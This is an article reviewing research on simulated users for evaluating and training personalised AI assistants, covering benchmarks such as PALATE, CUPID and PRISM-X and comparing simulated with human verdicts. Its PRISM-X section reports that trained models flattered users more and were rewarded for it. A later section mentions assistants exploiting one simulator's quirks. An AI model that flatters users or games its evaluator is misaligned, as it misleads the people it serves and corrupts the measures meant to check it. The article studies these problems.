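
| Volunteer | Highest-scoring system | Its score | DeepSeek V4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-Max | 4.37 | 4.35 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.21 | 4.19 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.53 | 3.46 |
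| 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.89 | 3.83 |

Different models won for different volunteers, but this is only weak evidence that the volunteers' tastes differ. If everyone were given DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of their own winner, no volunteer's score would drop by more than 0.07 points, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim that the winners' leads are statistically significant. Fradkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Arena votes, where people often had different best models but gained little from getting their own.

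Qwen3-Max is better evidence that a system can suit one rubric well and another badly. It came first for volunteer 1 but thirteenth, 0.70 points behind the winner, for volunteer 4, whose rubric rewards control over actions and facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro's strong results across all five volunteers are harder to interpret. A smaller version of the model played every character in the training chats, so the simulations may be best suited to its style. There are other overlaps too, since the simulations' base model was one of the 16 systems and GPT-5.5 judged two other GPT models.

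The rankings were similar across rounds and judges. When Zhu and colleagues ranked the systems separately on each of the two rounds of conversations, the rankings by personal score had a correlation of 0.96. Rankings from two other LLM judges correlated with GPT-5.5's at 0.91 and 0.92. But every round and every judge relied on the same simulations and rubrics, so this agreement doesn't show whether they represent the volunteers accurately.

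The volunteers themselves would have to try the systems to find out. Zhu and colleagues say that having the same people evaluate every system would have been costly, so there is no human ranking of all 16 systems to compare with PALATE's. The study also covers only five people and only role-play. The ten characters may have appeared in the volunteers' training chats, so the study doesn't show how the simulations would behave with unfamiliar characters.

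### Fit and learning

PALATE gave each system general rules for role-playing, a description of its character and the current conversation, but none of the volunteers' histories. Each conversation started with no record of the previous one. A system could adapt to a volunteer within a conversation, but PALATE does not score that separately.

The study therefore measures fit, meaning how well a system's behaviour suits a person. Learning is an improvement in fit that comes from evidence about that person. A high PALATE score could help someone choose a system, but it doesn't show that the system has learned anything about its user.

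### Users made from reward models

Benchmarks that do measure learning mostly use invented users, because these come with an answer key.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, define each user with a formula. They took ten reward models and gave each user a different set of weights:

$$R^{i}(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^{i}\,RM_b(x,y)$$

User $i$'s score for answer $y$ to request $x$ is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores. The benchmark has 10,402 requests with eight good answers each, so the formula gives every user a favourite and a least favourite answer to each request.

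These users disagree much more than prompted personas do. The most popular answer won a majority of the users' votes on only about half of the requests, compared with nearly 90% for the personas. Still, 1,000 such users have fewer distinct tastes than the number suggests. Zollo and colleagues drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random weights that add up to 1, with its parameter $\alpha$ set to 0.05. The squares of a user's ten weights then have an expected sum of

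$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1+10\alpha}=\frac{1.05}{1.5}=0.70$$

The sum would be 1 for a user who copied one reward model and 0.5 for a user who split the weight equally between two. A typical user therefore relies heavily on a single reward model, and an assistant can learn a lot by identifying it.

To test learning, Zollo and colleagues gave a small chat model up to five of a user's earlier requests, with the answers the user liked most or least. The model then answered a new request, and the user's formula scored the result. The model scored highest when it was given only favourite answers, but it also scored higher with the user's *least* favourite answers labelled as favourites than with no examples. Zollo and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the examples, which all came from stronger models than the one they were testing. Improvement over giving no examples therefore combines learning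 a user's taste with copying better writing. Giving the model another user's favourites would separate the two.

A second experiment involved users whose earlier requests might be unrelated to the new one. The researchers looked for similar users among 10,000 others and borrowed examples from them. This worked slightly better than relying on the user's own examples. The researchers offer their simulated users as a difficult practice problem for people developing personalisation methods, and don't claim that the users are realistic.

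### Preferences that depend on the situation

A PersonalLLM user applies the same weights to every request, but real people want different things in different situations. The *CUPID* benchmark (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) simulates users whose preferences change with the situation. One is a researcher who wants classical arguments in work for Dr. Chen, after earlier disagreements over newer methods, but computational arguments in work with Dr. Park.

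The model under test reads eight earlier conversations and a new request, then states which preference applies. The benchmark has 756 cases based on 252 personas. In a third of the cases, the history includes an opposite preference from another context. In another third, the user's preference has changed over time.

GPT-4o scores each answer by breaking the true preference and the model's guess into short checklists. Precision is the share of the guess that is right, and recall is the share of the true preference that the guess covers. Partial matches earn half a point. Of the ten models tested, all from early 2025 or before, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a precision of 49.1% and a recall of 64.6%. These rose to 69.6% and 84.5% when it received only the relevant conversations, so much of the difficulty was in telling which earlier conversations mattered. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's worst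 answers, 86% of the errors came from applying a preference from the wrong context. An assistant with the note "Ruth dislikes lists" could make the same mistake when she asks for a packing list for a school trip.

The models handled changed preferences better than expected, and most scored higher on those cases than on the others. This is probably because they gave more weight to recent conversations, which usually contained the current preference.

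CUPID tests whether a model can learn a user's preferences from a record of earlier conversations, which is easier to arrange than a live conversation but less like using an assistant. Other models wrote both sides of those conversations, so the model being tested could not ask questions or try things out. The simulated user also kept giving feedback until the assistant fully met the preference, whereas real users often give up sooner. Kim, Lee and colleagues wanted every preference to be possible to infer, and people checked that the conversations revealed it.

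### Two weeks in a simulated home

In *ProPerSim*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) tracked an assistant's learning day by day. They created 32 residents with different combinations of personality traits and simulated each one's daily life in a house. Every two and a half minutes, the assistant could make a suggestion or stay silent. A model judged each decision on the resident's behalf, using a different scoring guide for each resident. It gave one point each for matching the resident's tastes, coming at the right time, not coming too often or too rarely, and communicating well and safely.

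The assistant wrote two options at each step, and the resident's scores determined which was better. At the end of each day, the researchers trained the assistant to favour the better options. Its average score rose from 2.2 out of 4 on the first day to about 3.3 after two weeks. An untrained version that could read its own past scores began at about 2.6 and ended at about 2.5.

Much of what the trained assistant learned may have had little to do with the individual residents. At first it made 24 suggestions an hour, one at every opportunity. By the end it made about six, a change almost anyone would welcome. The scores for frequency, timing and communication improved most, while the overall score for personal taste hardly changed. Kim, Choi and colleagues explain that the assistant had become quieter, and silence scored lower on taste than suggestions did. Among the suggestions it did make,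 the taste score rose from 0.77 to 0.83 out of 1.

Moving a trained assistant into another resident's house would show how much of the improvement was specific to the resident it was trained on. So would training an assistant on 31 residents and testing it on the remaining one. The researchers don't report either experiment.

The assistant also received far more feedback than a real person would give. Rating two options every two and a half minutes comes to 768 ratings in a sixteen-hour day. Graduate students found 90.5% of a sample of the ratings reasonable, but a reasonable rating isn't necessarily the one a particular person would give. These residents have no real counterparts, so their ratings can't be checked against a real person's.

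### Four months of reactions

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test with much less feedback. Its four users are based on characters in the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. A model inferred from the transcripts how each character would want an assistant to behave, for instance how much it should explain and whether it should ask before acting. There are 14 such preferences, with separate settings for work and personal life. The researchers checked the model's conclusions against the scenes it cited, and chose the settings themselves where the transcripts gave no usable evidence.

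Each assistant then went through 99 sessions covering four months of the user's life. In all but five, the simulated user reacted to what the assistant had just done without naming the preference. The other five were scripted events that each changed one preference, such as a message sent too early that made the user want to approve future messages. Afterwards, the assistant faced new tasks that forced it to choose a setting, and it was scored on how often it chose correctly.

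This design measures learning more directly than the other benchmarks because Li and colleagues also ran every model without memory. Three of the four memory systems looked up stored notes that seemed relevant to the request, and these did no better than no memory. The fourth kept its notes in files and improved the assistant's choices, but it also applied preferences in situations where they didn't belong, much as the models in CUPID had.

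If a simulated user is based on a famous character, the assistant may already know the answers. When Li and colleagues told a model who the character was, it guessed 53.2% of the settings correctly. After they changed the names and places, it guessed 46.4% correctly, close to the 45.2% expected by chance. A test that simulates a well-known writer such as Gwern would need a similar check, because the assistant may have been trained on his work.

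### Knowing a preference and acting on it

CUPID also had models respond to the new request, and an LLM judge scored how well each response met the preference from 1 to 10. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 7.68, and its score rose to 9.66 when the prompt included the preference. The other models also improved, which suggests that assistants can follow a preference once it is stated.

Later results are less encouraging. *Leto* (2026) describes tests of memory systems on PrefEval, a benchmark in which a user states a preference and later makes a request that it applies to. With the full conversation in its context, an agent followed the preference only 3.3% of the time. *Leto*'s method writes a short profile of the user and includes it with every request. The preference then reached the agent in 84% of cases, and the agent followed it in 64% of those, or about 54% overall. The other memory systems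 did worse on both measures. Li and colleagues likewise found that assistants often kept to their default behavior even when they had the right preference available.

The way the preference is presented may explain much of the difference. In CUPID's most favourable condition, the model sees only the relevant preference alongside the request. An assistant with months of notes has a harder task. A test of learning should therefore check both what the assistant can predict about its user and what it writes for her. For example, Ruth's note-taker might correctly predict that she would reject a bulleted list but still send her one.

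### A benchmark built on real conversations

In all these benchmarks of learning, a model or a formula stands in for the user. Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlpsBench* that dialogues written by models are a poor substitute for real ones, because they are too alike and because simulated users state their preferences too openly, where real people often only hint at them. Kang and colleagues' travel-planning experiment supports the second criticism, since their assistant models revealed several times as many wishes per message as real users did.

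Xiao and colleagues instead selected 2,500 dialogues from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and language models. The dialogues run from 6 to 249 turns. A model listed what each dialogue revealed about the user, and human annotators checked the lists. The benchmark tests four abilities: extracting this information from the dialogue, updating it, finding the item relevant to a new request, and using it in a response.

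The best general models scored 0.67 out of 1 for extraction and 0.78 for updating. They were much better at finding a relevant item, and the strongest still succeeded about 95% of the time when it was mixed in with 1,000 unrelated ones. How well models used the information depended on what the request called for. Gemini 3 Flash followed the user's general preferences in 75% of its responses, more than any other model. But it kept real facts about the user apart from role-play in only 30% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 84%. Adding a memory system to a smaller model made this confusion worse in every case. This matters for anyone training or testing an assistant on chats like those in PALATE, where users role-play.

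The criticism of synthetic dialogues matters because models can differ much more in how well they pick up implied preferences than stated ones. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 55% of the information that users had given directly but only 0.3% of what they had implied. DeepSeek-v3.2 recovered 54% of the direct information and 47% of the implied. If every simulated user stated her preferences openly, the two models would look almost equally good at learning about people.

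The criticism applies less to CUPID and to Li and colleagues' benchmark, where users reveal their preferences only through feedback. AlpsBench also contains synthetic material. GPT-5.2 wrote the test requests and the new dialogues for the updating task, and people then checked them. Xiao and colleagues kept only users who had revealed at least one preference indirectly, so the dialogues aren't typical of WildChat. DeepSeek-v3.2 wrote the first draft of the lists, which may have helped it get the top score for extraction.

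A bigger problem for testing whether an assistant has learned what someone wants is that the people in WildChat never saw the new responses. Annotators and an LLM judge decided what these people preferred and whether a response fit those preferences. Real conversations provide more realistic evidence about a user, but they don't include her opinion of the new responses.

### No study yet combines a real person with measured learning

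No study published by early December 2026 appears to have trained a simulation on one real person's messages, let an assistant learn from that simulation over several conversations, and measured whether the assistant improved. PALATE uses real people but doesn't measure learning, and the benchmarks that do measure it don't simulate a real person.

Each user in *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) combines a persona from a public collection with three randomly assigned preferences. *TellOnce* (2026) tests whether agents learn from the corrections of three simulated users, whose profiles the agents never see. *COPE* (2026) follows invented users through 51 interactions each. According to the paper, taking many real people through the whole process would be expensive, and storing a lasting record of each person would require careful privacy protection.

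A few studies come closer by using data from real people. *Beyond expert users* (2026) bases its simulated shoppers on real customers' purchases or ratings, but the assistant has only one conversation to learn what they want. Dou and colleagues checked their simulated users against real conversations, also one session at a time, and suggest testing them over several sessions. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, simulated users based on real participants' profiles rank four assistants, but these users are prompted personas, and the assistants don't learn further from them.

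*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* has the strongest evidence of adaptation to real people. The researchers trained an assistant on about 100,000 examples from simulated users, then let it adapt to 34 real participants over several sessions. Participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted. The simulated users weren't copies of these participants, so the study can't show whether learning from a simulation of someone helps an assistant adapt to that person.

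The parts for such an experiment already exist. The five PALATE volunteers agreed to the release of their adapters, and twenty conversations per system is as many as Ruth's note-taking assistant had with her simulation. Another team could give each system a memory that lasts through all twenty, then compare its first replies with its last ones and with those of a copy without memory. The team could also run a swap test by scoring each adapted system with the other four volunteers' simulations and rubrics. The volunteers would then need to rate only a sample of replies from before and after learning, which is far less work than trying all 16 systems from the beginning.

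## Comparing simulated users' verdicts with those of real people

In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues had real people and simulations of those same people judge the same AI assistants. In September 2025 they brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in the original PRISM study, and asked them to compare four assistants without knowing which was which. Two had been trained on ratings PRISM participants gave in 2023. The team then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The results are evidence about whether training on one person's ratings produces an assistant that suits that person, and whether a simulation would reach the same verdict as the person.

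### The four assistants

| Assistant | What it had to go on |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | Nothing about PRISM participants (Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it) |
| Pooled | The same model, trained further on all PRISM participants' ratings together |
| Personalised | The same model, trained on the same ratings, with a separate code for each participant |
| Prompted | A Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt |

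The pooled assistant was trained with direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. The personalised assistant was trained with a variant that gives each participant a code of ten vectors, which the model processes before the conversation as if they were words. Each code is a mixture of components shared by all participants, so the model only has to learn the mixture for each person.

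Suppose participant $u$ preferred answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for request $x$. Training compares the new model $\pi$ with the original model $\pi_0$ and tries to increase the margin

$$m(u)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x,u)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x,u)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}$$

by minimising the loss

$$-\alpha\log\sigma(m(u))-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m(u_0))$$

Here $\sigma$ converts a margin into a probability, $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original, and $u_0$ is a generic code for an unknown user. The first term fits the model to this participant's preferences, the second fits it to people's preferences in general, and the weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

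The prompted assistant had four versions, which the researchers assigned at random. It ran on a model with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and its prompt contained the participant's demographics, either alone or with GPT-4o's summary of their preferences. The versions differed little, so Kirk and colleagues mostly report them together.

Each participant completed four rounds: one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversial topic and one on their emotional wellbeing. They typed an opening message, saw four unlabelled answers in random positions and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four assistants side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for it per week. The assistants had learned from two-year-old data, but 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 statement of how AI should behave still reflected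 their preferences.

### A small gain from individual training

| Assistant | Participants' favourite opening answer | Rating after the conversation, relative to unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 |

The personalised and pooled assistants had trained on the same ratings, but only the personalised one had information about who gave each one. Participants rated the personalised assistant 1.46 points higher out of 100, a small but statistically significant difference. The pooled assistant scored 4.33 points above the unmodified model, so about three-quarters of the personalised assistant's 5.78-point advantage over that model came without individual tailoring. When participants ranked the assistants, they placed the personalised one above the pooled one in an estimated 51% of cases (±2 points).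 They would have paid ten cents a week more for it, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Even the remaining 1.46 points may not all reflect individual preferences. The two training methods also differ in other ways, such as the extra vectors and the second term in the loss, and these differences could make answers slightly better for everyone. Testing a fifth assistant that used the personalised model with another participant's code would have separated the two explanations.

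Kirk and colleagues suggest that the gain was so small partly because what people ask about is related to what they like, so a pooled model can learn that certain requests call for certain kinds of answer. If participants returned to the same subjects in the same style, the pooled model was already partly adapted to them. Each participant had also given only about 46 ratings in 2023, so more data per person might have helped.

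The prompted assistant did badly partly because it wrote less. Its first answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified model and 355 for the two trained ones, and every extra 100 characters raised the odds of being a participant's favourite by 57%. After adjustment for length, participants no longer ranked the prompted assistant significantly lower than the unmodified model or chose it significantly less often, while the personalised assistant kept an advantage over the unmodified model. These were small models with simple prompts, so the result is weak evidence about the memory features of commercial assistants.

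People also rewarded some questionable behaviour. The trained models flattered users more than the other models did, and among conversations of the same length, participants rated the more flattering ones higher. A simulation that reproduced these ratings perfectly would also reward flattery.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

To simulate each participant, GPT-4o received their demographics, their description of themselves and their values, and their statement about how AI should behave. In one version, it read the real participant's conversations with the four assistants and then ranked the assistants. In the other, it talked to the four assistants itself before ranking them. Kirk and colleagues compared both versions with the human rankings in 1,855 rounds that had no technical errors.

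Simulated users and real people ranked the assistants similarly overall. The team converted the rankings into a score for each assistant that estimates how often it would come first. The simulated scores correlated with the human ones at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the transcripts and 0.98 when it held its own conversations.

With only four assistants, however, a high correlation is easy to get. The human scores were 0.31 for the personalised assistant, 0.30 for the pooled one, 0.22 for the unmodified one and 0.17 for the prompted one. Swapping the first two scores still gives a correlation of 0.99 with the original list.

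The transcript-reading simulation made this mistake and ranked the pooled assistant first. A developer relying on it would have concluded that individual training made the assistant slightly worse, and the correlation of 0.99 would not have revealed the error. The version that held its own conversations ranked the pooled and individually trained assistants correctly, but this is weak evidence in its favour because people barely distinguished between them. A third version, which started from the participant's real opening message, also ranked those two correctly but swapped the unmodified and prompted assistants.

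### Predicting one participant's ranking

For individual participants, the team used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four assistants form six pairs. If two rankings put five pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings score 1, and random ones average 0.

This measure needs a population baseline. Kirk and colleagues don't report one, but their human results are enough to calculate it. A researcher who ignored the profiles and predicted the overall human ranking for everyone would get an average of 59% of pairs right, because the win rates for the six pairs are 51%, 59%, 65%, 58%, 64% and 57%. That gives a τ of about 0.18.

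| How the ranking was produced | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order | Favourite correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| The overall human ranking, for everyone | about 0.18 | 59% | about 31% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own 0–100 ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

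The simulation that held its own conversations predicted participants' rankings less well than one fixed ranking for everyone. The version that read transcripts did slightly better than the fixed ranking, but closed only about a tenth of the gap to the self-consistency ceiling of 0.57. Someone choosing between untested assistants would have no human ranking to use, so GPT-4o could still help them. But the scores provide little evidence that its rankings reflected individual participants' preferences.

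The simulator's success with transcripts may not depend on the profiles. The transcripts included the participant's replies, which may show annoyance or interest, and participants may have sent more messages to assistants they liked. A careful reader might notice these signs without a profile. Running the same test with another participant's profile would show how much the right profile adds.

The ceiling of 0.57 comes from comparing a participant's ratings with the same participant's ranking of the same conversations, minutes apart. It is easier to interpret for the simulation that read transcripts, because that version judged those same conversations. The other version had new conversations on other topics, and a real person who did the same might well have ranked the assistants differently the second time. Its fair ceiling is therefore probably lower, though Kirk and colleagues have no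 data on how much lower.

Position bias accounts for some of the errors. Humans slightly favoured the assistant on the far right, ranking it first 28.6% of the time (25% would be neutral). GPT-4o strongly favoured whichever assistant came first in its prompt. When it read transcripts, it ranked the first assistant best 33.8% of the time and the last one 15.0%. After its own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. Because the order was random, this bias largely cancels out over 1,855 rounds, but it can easily change the result of a single round. That helps explain why the group ranking was nearly right while the individual rankings were poor. Having the simulation judge each set of answers in several orders would reduce the bias.

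### How the simulated conversations differed

When told to discuss something controversial, the simulated participants leaned towards familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Real people also raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, UK immigration, and news more recent than GPT-4o's training data. The simulated participants also resembled one another far more than real people did, especially when they talked about emotional wellbeing. An assistant could therefore do well with all the simulated participants without having to handle the range of problems real people bring.

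The simulated participants also flattered the assistants much more than real people did. When another model scored users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits, real people averaged 1.18 for flattery and simulated ones 3.41. For natural writing, which includes fragments and mistakes, the averages were 7.28 and 2.27. The simulated participants repeated phrases from their profiles much more often too, so an assistant could learn their preferences by waiting for them to recite them.

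This behaviour made the assistants' answers more flattering, more specific and more opinionated than they were with humans. After a real user's message became more flattering, the assistant's next reply tended to flatter more too, whereas with simulated users it tended to flatter less. A company using these simulations to check whether flattery builds up over a conversation could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

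*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared simulations and people in situations where the AI's goals partly conflicted with the user's. The user's personality traits influenced the outcome in the simulations, but with real participants the AI's traits mattered more, especially its transparency. The simulations and the human study measured somewhat different things, but the result may mean that prompted personas act out their descriptions more strongly than people express their personalities. If so, simulated users could make personalisation look more valuable than it is.

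PRISM-X tested only prompted personas running on GPT-4o, a method Kirk and colleagues describe as relatively naive. Their results therefore don't show how well a simulation fine-tuned on someone's messages could perform.

### Do detailed profiles make the verdicts more reliable?

A fuller description might make a prompted persona more reliable without any training. Dou and colleagues tested this on the SimulatorArena conversations, where crowdworkers used nine assistants for mathematics tutoring or writing documents. In the basic version, GPT-4o played each worker and was given only the task and some background, such as the problem or the recipient of an email. In the detailed versions, it also received parts of a profile GPT-4o had extracted from the worker's real conversation. The profiles covered what the worker understood about the mathematics or wanted in the document, how they wrote,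 and how they responded to the assistant.

A separate copy of GPT-4o rated each simulated conversation from 1 to 10. Dou and colleagues then averaged the ratings for each of the nine assistants at each of three difficulty levels for tutoring, or for each of three document types for documents, which gave 27 averages per task. The best profile raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

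For tutoring, the best results came from the part of the profile that described habits of interaction, such as message length and how often people asked for clarification. For documents, the full profile worked best. Writing style alone made little difference in either task, which suggests that a simulation doesn't need to reproduce someone's grammar mistakes to give a useful overall verdict.

The improvement was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. With 27 points, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.89. Dou and colleagues also used the same data to pick the best of several profile types.

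The simulated ratings may also have matched the human ones partly because each profile was extracted from the same conversation the person rated. If a poor tutor confused a student, for example, the profile would record that the student struggled with the concepts, and the simulated student would then struggle with the same tutor. A stricter test would extract each profile from a person's conversation with one assistant and use it to predict that person's rating of a different assistant.

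Averaging also hides the differences that matter for personalisation. Among pairs of workers who used the same assistant for the same document topic, 41.9% gave conversation ratings more than one point apart. Some of this variation is noise, but a correlation between group averages can't show whether a profile helped predict any of it. On documents, the team's best simulator gave 17 of 18 assistants average conversation ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. Such a narrow range makes it hard to find the assistant that suits a particular user.

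Other comparisons suggest that prompted simulators still differ greatly from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the behaviour and ratings of 31 simulators with those of 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On a similarity index from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers gave complete information early, rarely pushed back when the assistant made a mistake, and rated the assistant more favourably than people did. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

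Fine-tuning did not guarantee realism in that study. The user model that Naous and colleagues trained on real ChatGPT conversations scored 62.0, and a model trained with the HumanLM method scored 46.9, both below most of the prompted models in the main comparison. Both were small, and neither was trained on customer-service conversations. A simulation of Ruth trained on her requests for letters might be similarly unreliable at simulating how she would ask to change a flight.

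In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an assistant's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users overstated assistants' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English, so an average that looks right for all users can be wrong for a particular group.

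In conversational search, *AutoSim* (2026) reports that changing a simulator's weights succeeded after prompting had failed. The original simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Better instructions and real examples changed the summary statistics, but a classifier could still easily tell real sessions from simulated ones. This gap and a bias in the evaluation disappeared only after the model's weights were changed. The gap was in users' behaviour, since the simulator's relevance judgements already agreed with those of official assessors.

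### Reacting to a bad assistant

A simulator used to compare assistants should react differently to good and bad ones, including ones unlike those in its training data. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two shopping assistants. The good one tried to help and searched the catalogue well. The bad one misread keywords, strayed off topic and used a deliberately weakened search. 897 paid participants held 4,146 conversations with them, then reviewed each conversation and recorded how they had felt at every turn.

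The team built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. The first used only a prompt, which included advice such as leaving the conversation when too annoyed. The second also retrieved three similar human conversations at every turn to use as examples. The third was trained further on the human conversations.

In the main test, the two simulators that used human data saw only conversations with the good assistant and then talked to the bad one. Like real customers, they became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations. The prompted simulator reacted less realistically. Human data can therefore teach a simulator something about how people respond to an assistant that isn't in the data, although this test included only one kind of bad assistant.

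None of the simulators passed as human under close inspection. A classifier trained on real and simulated conversations told them apart with 99% accuracy, and even a simple one that used only words and two-word phrases reached 92%. The fine-tuned simulator's faults were less obvious, and a classifier trained only on the prompted simulator's conversations mistook almost all of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations for human ones. A simulator can be detectably artificial and still react in roughly the right direction, so failing a Turing test doesn't by itself make it useless for comparing assistants.

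Satisfaction is also hard to judge from a transcript. An LLM judge's estimates of participants' satisfaction correlated only weakly with the participants' own reports (Kendall's τ = 0.165), and human readers did no better (0.155). The LLM judge and the readers agreed with each other much more closely (0.579), so they were evidently relying on similar clues and missing the same things. This may partly explain the weak results of the transcript-reading simulation in PRISM-X, and it is further evidence that a simulated judge needs the person's own ratings as well as her messages.

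Meshi and colleagues left open whether a more realistic simulator would produce a better assistant.

### Training assistants against simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulators, then had real people compare the results. The main simulators were all built on the same 14-billion-parameter model, and the rest of the training was identical.

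Three of the four user simulators relied on prompting, and the fourth was fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. The simplest prompted simulator was given a goal and told to act like a user. The second began with a real user's opening message, and the third was also told to adopt a manner, such as impatience. After each simulated conversation, two LLM judges, given the user's goal, scored the assistant. Reinforcement learning then trained the assistant towards behaviour that scored higher.

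In the human test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply at every turn.

| Assistant | Compared with | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | Original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | Trained with the simplest prompted simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
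| Trained with the simplest prompted simulator | Original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

After training with the prompted simulator, the assistant scored an average of 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator, up from 68.5. However, people showed no preference for the trained assistant over the original.

The fine-tuned simulators detected a difference between the two trained assistants that mattered to people and that the prompted simulator missed. With the prompted simulator, the assistants scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7, even though people clearly preferred one of them. With the fine-tuned simulator that one assistant had trained against, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. A second simulator, fine-tuned on different WildChat conversations, gave almost the same result (73.0 and 82.8), so the gap probably wasn't due to that assistant's familiarity with the first simulator.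 The LLM judges that gave these scores had also guided the training, so their biases may have contributed to all the results.

Participants didn't try the assistants trained with the two more elaborate prompted simulators. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, other LLM judges preferred those assistants to the one trained with the simplest prompt. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still beat the best of them 58.5% of the time. Using a larger model helped the fine-tuned simulator but didn't significantly help the prompted one. The gaps were largest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing and weren't significant in mathematics or coding, where the user's reactions matter less.

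This is good evidence for training a simulator on real users' messages, but this simulator learned from many people at once. Suh and colleagues measured whether assistants became better conversation partners in general, and gave them no history from the participants. An adapter trained on Ruth's 1,000 messages would have much less data, and training an assistant against it might teach the assistant the adapter's mistakes along with Ruth's habits.

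The goal also changes how to interpret tests with other simulators. Suh and colleagues want an assistant to keep its advantage when the simulator changes, because losing it suggests that the assistant has exploited one simulator's quirks. In a swap test, however, a researcher hopes to see some loss. To distinguish personalisation from exploiting quirks, a researcher could build a second simulation of Ruth from different data and a different base model. An assistant that has learned about Ruth should do well with both of her simulations and less well with Omar's.

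### Learning from invented people's preferences

Simulated people can also help an assistant learn how to personalise, even if none of them resembles its future users. In *FSPO* (short for few-shot preference optimisation), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on more than a million preferences from invented people. In each training example, the model sees several of one person's choices between answers and has to favour the answer that person would choose for a new question. It then adapts to a real user by reading a few of their choices, without further training.

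For general questions, the team created 1,500 personas that varied in age, gender and location. Short descriptions led to inconsistent choices. If a persona's diet was unspecified, for example, the model might prefer vegan cakes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When the description didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o chose at random and added a detail to the persona so that later choices would be consistent with it.

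This made the personas very consistent. The uncertainty in their choices was equivalent to picking the favoured answer about 66% of the time before the change and about 97% after it. At 97%, a persona would repeat a choice about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), while the real people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did so 68% of the time. Such steady preferences help teach a model to notice patterns, but they would make a test of the finished assistant too easy.

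Win rates were lower with real people than with invented users, but still substantial. With invented users, the personalised answers beat the original model's 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% when the model first wrote a description of the user. In a preliminary study, 50 real people each judged answers to 11 new questions. The personalised answers won 68.2% of the time against the original model and 72.3% against a model that had learned to imitate answers from the same synthetic data.

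These figures show that training on invented preferences can produce an assistant that real people prefer, but they are weaker evidence that it learned what each person wanted. A version listed only as "IPO", the name of the training method, wasn't included in the human study, but it beat the original model 72.4% of the time with invented users. It appears to be the same kind of preference training without the user's earlier choices. If so, about two-thirds of the gain over the original model with invented users came from better answers in general.

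PRISM-X participants ranked the personalised assistant above the unmodified one in about 59% of cases but above the pooled one in only 51%, which shows why the comparison is needed. Singh and colleagues' assistant may personalise much better, since their questions, on topics such as travel and hobbies, were chosen to bring out differences in taste. Having the assistant answer the same questions with another participant's choices in the prompt would measure this directly.

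### Ranking systems, training assistants and judging fit

Simulated users are useful for ranking systems when the differences are large. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o correctly ranked both trained assistants above the unmodified and prompted ones, and Dou and colleagues' simulations broadly followed human ratings. The benefits of personalisation may be too small to detect this way. In PRISM-X, the typical error in the simulated scores was 0.010 to 0.012, about the same as the gap between the personalised and pooled assistants.

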